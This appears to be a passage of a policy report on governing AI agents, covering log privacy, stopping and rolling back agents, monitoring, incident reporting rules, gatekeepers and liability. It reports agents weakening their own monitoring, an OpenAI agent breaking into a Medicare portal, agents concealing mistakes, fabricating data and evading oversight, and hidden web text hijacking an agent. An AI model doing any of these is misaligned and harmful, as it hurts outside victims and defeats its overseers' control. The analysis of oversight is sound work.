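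Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee for statistics. It adds random noise so that the published result would be almost as likely if any one person's records were missing. Let M be the noisy calculation, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's records. For every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose 12 people in a town used agents to book travel to a fertility clinic. With ε = 0.5, a standard method adds or subtracts a random amount that averages 2, so the published figure might be 10 or 15. Removing one person from the data would change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

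That much noise hardly matters in a count of 12,000, but it would swamp a count of 2. The protection also weakens as an organisation publishes more statistics about the same people. After ten such releases, the guaranteed limit could rise to e⁵, or about 148, which gives very little protection. Because the method is designed to hide any one person's contribution, it can't help investigate a particular purchase.

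Such an investigation needs identifiable records. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing them only when the investigator shows a compelling need, a third party approves the request, or both. The third party could be a judge, who can refuse a request for a customer's whole history if five entries would be enough. Chan and colleagues also accept that some high-risk or high-volume activity may justify routine access. For example, the US regulator of derivatives markets collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so it can combine their activity across brokers.

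Deleting records after a set time protects people even if these controls fail, and it need not break a hash chain. The deployer can store the text of the customer's request separately and log only a hash of the text combined with a random number, which prevents anyone from recovering a short request by guessing. After the deployer deletes the text and the random number, the rest of the chain can still be verified. But an investigator who arrives later will know only that the customer made a request at 09:14:02, not what it said.

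## Stopping an agent, undoing its actions and reporting incidents

A log can show that agent B guessed the wrong Friday, but the customer still has a ticket for 18 December. Four measures could help, and phrases such as "switching the agent off" don't make clear which one is meant.

| Measure | What it does | In the flight example | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Halts a running process | The customer presses "stop" and agent A does nothing more | Agents B and C, A's tokens and the ticket |
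| Revocation | Ends an agent's authority, so that others stop accepting its actions | The airline's server cancels the agents' tokens | The running agents and any completed purchase |
| Rollback | Reverses the effects of an action | The airline cancels the ticket and refunds £161 | Side effects, such as a higher fare for the right Friday |
| Compensation | Pays for what nobody can reverse | B's company pays the extra £46 that the right flight now costs | The mistake itself |

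### Why halting the agent is not enough

Suppose the customer notices the wrong date and presses "stop" at 09:15:05, two seconds after B reserved the seat. Agent A halts immediately. But B runs at the ticketing company, which hasn't been told to stop, so B still asks C to pay, and C pays the airline at 09:15:10. A's tokens remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them. To stop the purchase, A's deployer would have had to pass the instruction to B's company, and B's company to C's, within five seconds.

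Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause problems. Feng and colleagues point out that how well a stop button works depends on how the system handles actions already in progress, which it might abort or finish. If C halts before paying, the reservation lapses, but if it halts just after paying, the customer may own a ticket without knowing it. Some products also offer takeover, which lets the user take control of the task and, in this case, cancel the booking by hand.

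Revoking their tokens can cut off B and C's access without their companies' help, but only at services that check for revocation. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. If the customer revokes a one-hour token after five minutes, it may work for another 55. Shorter lifetimes reduce this exposure but require more frequent renewals.

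Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations may suspend far more than they need to if they cannot observe and contain a faulty AI system. For example, if the ticketing company can't tell which instance of B is misbehaving, it may have to halt all of them, including those halfway through other people's bookings.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. The ability to stop an agent should therefore not depend only on systems the agent can alter. In a case study of the OpenClaw agent, IMDA similarly recommends running kill switches on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with. A button that only sends the agent a message asking it to stop does not meet this condition, but a bank that can decline a payment does, as long as the agent has no administrative access to the bank's systems.

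### What monitoring can catch in time

Real-time monitoring suits clear rules about a single action, such as a spending cap. But many violations involve a sequence of actions, each of which is acceptable alone. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a customer database and then sends an email outside the company. Both actions may be part of its job, but together they could be a leak. Ordinary access controls miss this because they allow or forbid each type of action regardless of what came before. The paper proposes a separate policy engine that calculates, before each step:

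p = f(agent, steps so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

Here p is the probability that the proposed step would break a policy. If p is too high, the engine can block the step or ask a person. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments, so it is unclear how accurately a company could estimate p. An engine with poor estimates would miss leaks or interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

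Some violations involve several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that must keep its advisers' confidential deal information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose reply contains related information. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own, so a monitor has to track both agents' actions to detect the breach.

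Live monitoring of one agent cannot detect a small bias spread over thousands of bookings, or pricing agents at rival firms that drift towards higher prices. A firm can monitor all its own agents together, but no single firm can do this for a whole market.

### When a person has to approve

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, a monitor flags 1% of them, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag:

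10,000 × 0.01 × 2 minutes = 200 minutes

Suppose a company's agents take 100 actions a day that need human review, and each review takes two minutes. One person can do the reviews in 200 minutes. If the agents take ten times as many actions, the reviews take 2,000 minutes a day, or more than 33 hours, and the company would need at least five reviewers working eight-hour days. If it kept one reviewer working 200 minutes a day, each decision would get 12 seconds.

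The reviewer will probably stop paying close attention well before running out of time. Suppose 10 of the original 10,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 100 actions, including eight of the harmful ones. The other 92 flags are false alarms, so a reviewer who approved every flagged action without looking would be right 92% of the time. This encourages the reflexive approvals that South expects, especially because every refusal adds work and delay. Feng and colleagues add that an agent might subtly steer users towards approval.

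Flagging fewer actions saves time but lets more harmful actions through. At 100,000 actions a day, with one in a thousand still harmful, 100 would be harmful. If the company limited the monitor to 100 flags a day, even one false alarm would mean missing a harmful action.

A better policy is to have people review only the actions that can't be undone. Anthropic's study found that about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take 160 minutes. The company could let the rest proceed and reverse any mistakes later. But at 100,000 actions a day, even this would take nearly 27 hours of review a day, so human approval cannot be the main safeguard for a large fleet of agents.

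Approval also comes late, after the agent has already taken many steps. Kaptein and colleagues note that those steps may already contain a violation, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the request through steps that each look innocent. For example, a reviewer who sees only "Pay £161 to the airline?" has no reason to check whether the agent chose the Friday the customer meant.

### What rollback can reverse

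A deployer can prepare for rollback by storing, before each step, the action that would reverse it. If an agent books a flight, books a hotel and then emails the itinerary to a colleague, the software works backwards by sending a correction, cancelling the hotel and then cancelling the flight. Chan and colleagues treat when to undo a decision as a separate question, since the technology only makes undoing possible. How much can be undone varies a great deal between domains.

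**Payments.** A refund is a new payment in the opposite direction, so someone has to agree to make it. Card networks have a process for disputing payments. An instant bank transfer is harder to recover once the recipient has moved the money, and nobody can reverse a confirmed Bitcoin payment without the recipient's cooperation. Refunding the ticket also depends on the airline's terms. US rules generally require airlines to let customers hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours if they book at least a week before departure, but a London–Lisbon passenger may have no such right.

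Changes to files are the easiest to undo, provided there is a backup that the agent can't delete. But restoring a backup also removes any good work done since it was made, and it doesn't correct copies that other people have already used.

An agent's operator can delete a post the agent published or send a correction, but readers may have already saved or acted on the original. The operator also cannot make a leaked medical record secret again.

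An agent can't always undo its physical effects. If it wrongly turns off a pharmacy's refrigerator, it can turn it back on, but the medicine inside may have spoiled, in which case the only remedy left is compensation.

### Moral hazard

Easy rollback can make people careless. Suppose checking a booking takes 50p worth of a traveller's time, and 1% of unchecked bookings contain a mistake that costs £160. Not checking costs the traveller £1.60 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If airlines had to refund every mistake in full, the traveller would save 50p by not checking, and the airlines would be left with the unsold seats. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears the loss. A dishonest user could even have an agent book seats they never intend to keep.

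Insurers have long dealt with this problem by making the customer bear part of the loss. If the traveller had to pay the first £60 of each mistake, not checking would cost 60p on average, and checking would be worthwhile again. Any amount above £50 would have this effect. An insurer could also raise the premium after a claim, or refuse to cover large purchases that nobody approved.

These terms work only if they apply to whoever can prevent the mistake. Charging the traveller £60 does little to improve B, whose company would need a similar incentive. The insurer also must know roughly how often agents make mistakes and what the mistakes cost. For a new kind of agent, it may have few past claims to estimate from, which is one reason to collect incident reports.

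### The Medicare breach

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop in May, uses "incident reporting" only for formal notice to a designated authority. It calls the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments "information sharing". A breach in Australia a month later showed what can happen without a clear procedure for giving notice.

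OpenAI had given an internal agent the task of researching medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament:

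- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review covering "billions" of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.

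The news reached the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident might also have compromised three other government systems.

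According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The delay had several causes, and a reporting deadline would have addressed only one. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, and a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. It then waited at least 29 days to tell Australia. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have removed about four weeks of the delay. The rest of the delay occurred inside the Australian government, which needed a monitored contact address and a plan for passing the warning on.

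### OpenAI's published cases

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of its models misbehaving during training or evaluation. The cases included attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI also promised to disclose such cases more systematically, including attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems.

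By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" and took months to discover and disclose them.

The 19 cases show that such incidents happen at a leading developer, but not how often. OpenAI chose where to look and what to publish, and nobody knows how many cases its searches missed. A company that searches harder will find more to report, so ranking developers by their number of published cases would penalise the most open ones.

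### Who has to report, and how soon

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
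| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control that causes injury or death | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | Breaches of personal data that put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
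| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incidents | The cybersecurity agency CISA | 72 hours, once the rules are final |

Article 73 will have little practical effect before December 2027, when the first of the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply. The American infrastructure rules were still pending in late September 2026, and important details were unsettled (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

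None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The data protection and infrastructure laws put the duty on the organisation that suffers an incident, which may not know about it, rather than on the company whose agent caused it. The AI laws put the duty on developers, but mostly for severe harm, and they require reports to authorities in their own jurisdictions. An intrusion that injured nobody and exposed no patient records probably falls below their thresholds. Australia's government plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027.

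*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much lower threshold. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to make a documented case that it is safe for national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. A developer that had claimed its agents could not break into outside systems would therefore have to report a breach like the Medicare one. The drawback is that an agency receiving reports of every minor anomaly could have too little time to assess each one, like the reviewer with 12 seconds per decision.

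### American guidance on rogue agents

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives guidance on agents that act outside their instructions. Its ten practices range from limiting agents' access to notifying the government and informing the public. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on isolated test environments. The guidance is voluntary, so it adds no legal duties to those in the table.

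The guidance's main contribution may be its definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or security measures its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. On 27 June, twelve days before the agents' first recorded actions against Hugging Face, OpenAI received an alert about a scan of its research network, which would probably have qualified as at least a near-miss. The guidance also advises companies to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, two days before the first recorded actions.

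The definition of a control incident leaves out actions that an attacker caused. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent empty its user's bank account, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions, although the victim loses as much as if the agent had misbehaved on its own. That distinction is useful for studying why agents misbehave, but a reporting system based only on it would miss a lot of harm. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed. The guidance does advise developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, and to coordinate with affected parties.

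The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. For agents already in use, it is less clear who is responsible for what. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) lists as future work both clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users and updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. If agent B bought tickets that nobody had asked for, the model's developer, the ticketing company and the customer could each reasonably assume that one of the others would report it.

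## Websites, payment networks and cloud providers as gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a service, payment network or computing provider that an agent must pass through to act, and it can set conditions for access. An airline, for example, can refuse a faulty booking agent's next request without waiting for an incident report. It could also admit only agents that present a signed identifier or a certificate, accept at most 20 fare searches a minute from each agent (a rate limit), or decline any purchase above a limit the customer has signed. Developers then have a commercial reason to meet the conditions even if no law requires it, because an agent that can't book flights is hard to sell. But the conditions have little effect if the agent can achieve the same result some other way.

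### A separate entrance for agents

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent channel" for an interface that separates agents' traffic from other traffic on an existing service. An airline could give agents a programming interface with fields for the date, the passenger and the highest acceptable price, while people kept using the website. If a fault made thousands of agents reserve seats at once, the airline could close the channel and human customers could still book. The airline could also require a signature on every request in the channel without inconveniencing human customers.

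Developers will accept such conditions only if the channel is worth having. Suppose an agent completes a booking with probability *q*c through the channel and *q*p through ordinary web pages, and each completed booking is worth *v* to the developer. The developer gains from joining if:

(*q*c − *q*p) × *v* > cost per booking of meeting the conditions

If a booking is worth £5 to the developer and the agent succeeds 95% of the time through the channel but only 60% of the time on web pages, the channel is worth £1.75 per attempted booking. The developer will put up with a fair amount of registration and signing for that. If the agent improves to 93% on web pages, the channel is worth only 10p per attempt. Agent channels are therefore easiest to establish while agents still often fail on pages built for people.

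By late 2026, much of that advantage had gone. Comet's assistant could buy a ticket on Southwest's ordinary website, and most of the agents Wang and colleagues tested finished their tasks, which included booking flights, within three minutes. Channels are still faster and cheaper. An agent that works from screenshots has to call its model repeatedly as it moves through a site, while a programming interface can return 50 fares in one reply. The difference matters much less to someone buying one ticket than to a travel platform that runs millions of searches.

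To get agents to use its channel, a website now probably has to offer something extra there, such as fares it will hold for an hour, or keep agents off its ordinary pages. To keep them off, it has to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. Blocking agents also raises the question of whether a website may turn away an agent sent by its customer.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first US appeals court ruling on that question came in August 2026, in a case about Comet's assistant. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*,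 Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours.

Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter dated 31 October (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025) and sued a few days later. Amazon compared Perplexity's conduct to trespass with "code rather than a lockpick", while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying (Insurance Journal, 2025).

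Amazon sued under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian counterpart. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. On 9 March 2026 a district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is still going on. It found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*

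The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction on 30 March and cancelled it on 4 August. The judges reasoned as follows:

1. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and that word means a person or an organisation. The assistant is a tool.
2. Comet runs on the customer's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to click. Only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon.
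3. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers, and Perplexity is not.

The Californian law is broader because it also covers a person who causes unauthorised access, but the judges rejected the claim under it for the same reason. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

Earlier cases supported different answers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook, but assumed, without examining the point, that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a district court found no access by a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. Comet's assistant does more than that extension, but Perplexity's servers likewise had no direct contact with the website.

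The third step is the weak point because Perplexity's servers choose the clicks, and most browser makers do much less than that. Perplexity compared the assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout, and Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had likened it to a human shopper. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the judges left this dispute unresolved. The result also depends on where the browser runs. Services such as Browser Use and Skyvern can run it in the cloud, so their machines contact the shop directly. An agent run this way could buy the same item from the same page, with little difference visible to the shop, but have a weaker defence.

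The court ruled narrowly, writing that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling but warned that Perplexity might still lose on other grounds. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin,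 2026). The August ruling depended on what those servers did, so proving that Perplexity's account was false could reopen the hacking claims.

Amazon had blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, and that Meta had never told Amazon the agent would visit. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

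After the August ruling, a website in Amazon's position may still refuse a customer's agent, but it has to enforce the refusal itself. It can block the agent if it can recognise it, or sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn largely failed to stop the data company hiQ with the federal hacking law, but won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon's agreement with shoppers, however, binds the shoppers, and few retailers want to sue their customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling, also sees a risk that if websites fill their terms with access rules, people could break them without knowing it.

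The dispute also exposes a problem for agent identifiers. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves partly so it can turn them away. An agent that complies loses access to the store, while one that passes for a person may keep it. More agents will identify themselves honestly if they can expect websites to admit them on reasonable terms.

### How payment schemes record what the user authorised

Card networks have an easier position than websites, because a shop that wants to be paid by card has to use them. Mastercard announced Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce a day later. Both build on tokenisation, which phone wallets already use. The network replaces the card number with a substitute that works only in a particular setting. For the flight to Lisbon, the process would look roughly like this:

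1. The customer adds a card to the agent, and the bank confirms that the customer is the cardholder.
2. The network issues a payment token for that agent to use.
3. The customer approves an instruction, such as one ticket for up to £200, with a fingerprint or another secure login.
4. The agent presents the token along with details of the purchase. The network can compare the details with the instruction, and the bank can see that an agent is paying.

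The customer can cancel the payment token without replacing the card, and a thief who copies it will struggle to use it elsewhere. To help shops decide whether to let an agent in, Visa added its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Under the protocol, agents that Visa has approved sign their requests to the shop. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a signed record that links the customer, the instruction and the purchase. Each company sees only the parts of the record it needs.

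Google's AP2 records the customer's wishes in more detail, in signed documents called mandates. In the version Google launched in September 2025, a customer who expected to be asleep when the agent found a fare would go through these steps:

1. The customer's phone displays the limits: one ticket from London to Lisbon on 11 December for at most £200. The customer signs them, creating an "intent mandate".
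2. The agent finds a flight, and the airline signs an offer that states the exact flight and price.
3. The agent prepares a "cart mandate" for that offer. Ordinary software checks the offer against the customer's limits.
4. A "payment mandate" tells the bank and the card network that an agent is involved and whether the customer was present.

If the customer is awake, the customer signs the final cart instead. Either way, the signed documents are evidence if someone disputes the purchase.

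A check against the date in the signed mandate could have stopped agent B from buying the ticket for 18 December. If the customer had signed only "Lisbon, under £200", with no date, the wrong ticket would have passed every check.

None of these schemes helps when an agent pays with a card stored in the customer's account at a shop, as Comet's assistant did at Southwest. The bank then sees an ordinary purchase. Card networks could encourage shops to use the new schemes by protecting them from losses when they do. They have done this with 3-D Secure, the extra identity check on some online payments. A shop that uses it generally doesn't bear the loss if the payment is fraudulent.

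### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many agents run. They can confirm a customer's identity before giving them access, a check often called "know your customer" after the rules for banks. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and IP addresses, and to verify the customer's identity. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

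That requirement concerned training, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Running agents is much harder to spot. Suppose a server with eight chips can run the model for 100 busy agents at once, and each chip rents for $3 an hour.

| Agents running at once | Servers | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A share of one | A share of eight | Under $1 |
| 700 | 7 | 56 | $168 |
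| 10,000 | 100 | 800 | $2,400 |

On these assumptions, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have looked like a modest business customer. A provider whose threshold for review was 50 servers would review only customers running more than 5,000 agents, and a customer with 10,000 could avoid review by splitting them among three providers. Even with a large account, the provider would struggle to tell whether the chips were running shopping agents or a customer-service chatbot without looking inside the machines, which business contracts usually restrict.

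Many operators send requests to a model vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of renting these chips, and run the rest of the agent's software on a cheap rented machine. The vendor is then the more useful gatekeeper because it can see what the model reads and writes.

Customer checks are more useful after something has gone wrong. If an airline traces harmful requests to a rented machine, the provider can shut that machine down, whether it runs one agent or 10,000. The customer's verified name then gives investigators a lead. But criminals can rent with stolen identities or hijack another customer's machine, so the name may belong to another victim.

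### Agents that run at home

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and someone who runs an agent on one at home doesn't need a model vendor or a cloud provider. The best open-weight models are some months behind the closed ones, which companies offer only through their own services.

Most home users don't have enough memory to run some of the strongest open-weight models, which have about a trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, the parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Desktop computers with enough memory have sold for around $10,000, but they run such models slowly. Users without one have to choose a smaller, weaker model or rent machines from a cloud provider.

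| Gatekeeper | Does an agent at home need it? | How the owner could avoid its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | No | No need to |
| Cloud provider | Only for a very large model or many agents | Use a smaller model or buy more hardware |
| Internet provider | Yes, but it mostly sees which sites the agent visits, not what it does there | Hide the destinations with a virtual private network |
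| Website or email service | Yes, to book, post or send messages | Have the agent pose as a person, or break in |
| Card network and bank | Yes, to pay by card | Use a stolen card or cryptocurrency |

Websites and payment companies therefore remain the main gatekeepers for these agents. Their conditions apply wherever the model runs, provided they can recognise the agent or require the same proof from everyone. A bank that requires the cardholder's fingerprint for a £200 payment doesn't need to know whether the request came from an agent. Agents can avoid the card networks by using cryptocurrency, and in 2025 the American exchange Coinbase launched a system that lets software pay websites in digital dollars. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, may still act as a gatekeeper because it can freeze coins held at a particular address.

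Under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a shop that objects to a home user's AI agent can take legal action only against the user, because no company's server is choosing the clicks.

Gatekeepers have the most influence over agents seeking something from an honest business, such as a ticket or a refund, and much less over agents that break in. For example, the OpenAI agent that breached the Medicare portal did so after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

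### Concentration of power

The main objection to relying on gatekeepers is that they have their own interests. A company with the power to exclude dangerous agents can also use it against competitors by claiming that they are dangerous.

Amazon, for example, may have commercial reasons to keep outside shopping agents off its site. It began building its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). It also earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sponsored products that an outside agent might ignore. When Amazon told several AI companies' bots to stay off its site in 2025, Digiday quoted the analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas as saying that if AI shopping was the future, "Amazon wants to build it itself".

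Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere. Agents do leak passwords, and customers may blame the store when an agent buys the wrong thing. An Amazon spokesperson quoted by Constantin compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But if Meta made Muse identify itself and proved that it kept no passwords, and Amazon still refused it, the security explanation would be hard to believe. Amazon also objects that Muse bypasses the personalised recommendations on its shopping pages, a complaint about who influences the customer that has little to do with safety.

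Civil liberties groups raised wider concerns during the appeal. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, argued that letting website owners control which tools people use to visit their sites would undermine competition. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), which summarizes a brief the institute and the ACLU filed together, warned that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalists and researchers from automatically collecting information from websites.

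Payment networks have used their position for purposes unrelated to fraud. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks after it published US diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of a crime. Visa and Mastercard now decide which agents to approve for their schemes. A small developer that both networks rejected would have trouble selling a shopping agent.

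Open certification could reduce this dependence. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, did something similar for website security. Website owners once commonly paid for the certificate behind the browser's padlock and installed it by hand. Since late 2015, Let's Encrypt has issued certificates free and automatically to anyone who can prove control of a web address, usually by placing a file there for its software to find. The share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection rose from under 40% to nearly 58% in the service's first 19 months. Browser makers were also pressing websites to encrypt during that time, so Let's Encrypt accounts for only part of the increase.

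A service like Let's Encrypt could certify that a signing key belongs to a particular agent operator. A new company could then identify its agents without paying a card network or asking Amazon. But a certificate wouldn't oblige anyone to admit the agent. Browser makers chose to accept Let's Encrypt certificates, and Amazon could recognise an agent operator's certificate and still block its holder.

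Competition law can address a refusal to admit agents, though not easily. The EU's Digital Markets Act uses "gatekeeper" more narrowly, for very large platforms designated by the European Commission. Amazon's marketplace has been one since 2023. The Act forbids these platforms from ranking their own products above rivals' and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, but it was written before shopping agents were common and does not expressly require a marketplace to admit them. American antitrust law usually lets even a dominant company choose whom it deals with, apart from narrow exceptions. Cases are also slow. The FTC sued Amazon over other practices in September 2023, and the court set the trial for February 2027.

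Warner's bill would replace this case-by-case approach by requiring large platforms to admit registered agents, but it would also give the FTC control of the register. A more modest rule would let a platform set security conditions for agents, provided that it published them, applied them to its own agent and gave reasons for each refusal. Under that rule, Amazon could still require Muse to identify itself, but it would have to hold Alexa to the same standard and tell Meta what Muse must change to gain access.

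## Who is liable for what an agent does

A customer whose agent buys a ticket for the wrong Friday cannot sue the agent, because an AI agent is not a legal person. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property, owe money and appear in court. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A court therefore has to choose among the people and organisations involved, who may include the customer, the companies that run agents A and B, the model's developer and the airline.

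The choice depends partly on who the victim is. The customer has agreements with some of those companies, but a stranger usually has none. Suppose agent A, while checking whether a package holiday would be cheaper, gets into a small hotel's booking system and deletes its reservations. The hotel loses £20,000 and has never dealt with the customer or any company behind the agents.

| Route | What the claimant generally has to show |
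|---|---|
| Contract | The defendant made an agreement with the claimant and broke it |
| Agency law | Someone acted for the defendant with the defendant's authority |
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, took too little care and so caused foreseeable harm |
| Product liability | A defect in the defendant's product caused the harm, even if the defendant was careful |
| Vicarious liability | Someone the defendant answers for, usually an employee, committed a wrong in the course of the job |

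### Contract

Software can make binding contracts for the people who use it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The definition of "electronic agent" covers software much simpler than an AI agent, such as a program that reorders stock.

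In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But if a customer's agent buys a plane ticket that the customer had no reason to expect, the airline cannot rely on the purchase if it knew, or should have known, that the customer did not expect it. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

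Under either text, the customer probably owns the ticket for 18 December, because a request for one seat on an ordinary date gives the airline no reason to suspect a mistake. If B had bought 40 seats for one passenger, the airline should have noticed. UETA also lets people cancel some mistaken purchases when the seller's software gave them no chance to correct the error, but only if the person made the mistake rather than their agent.

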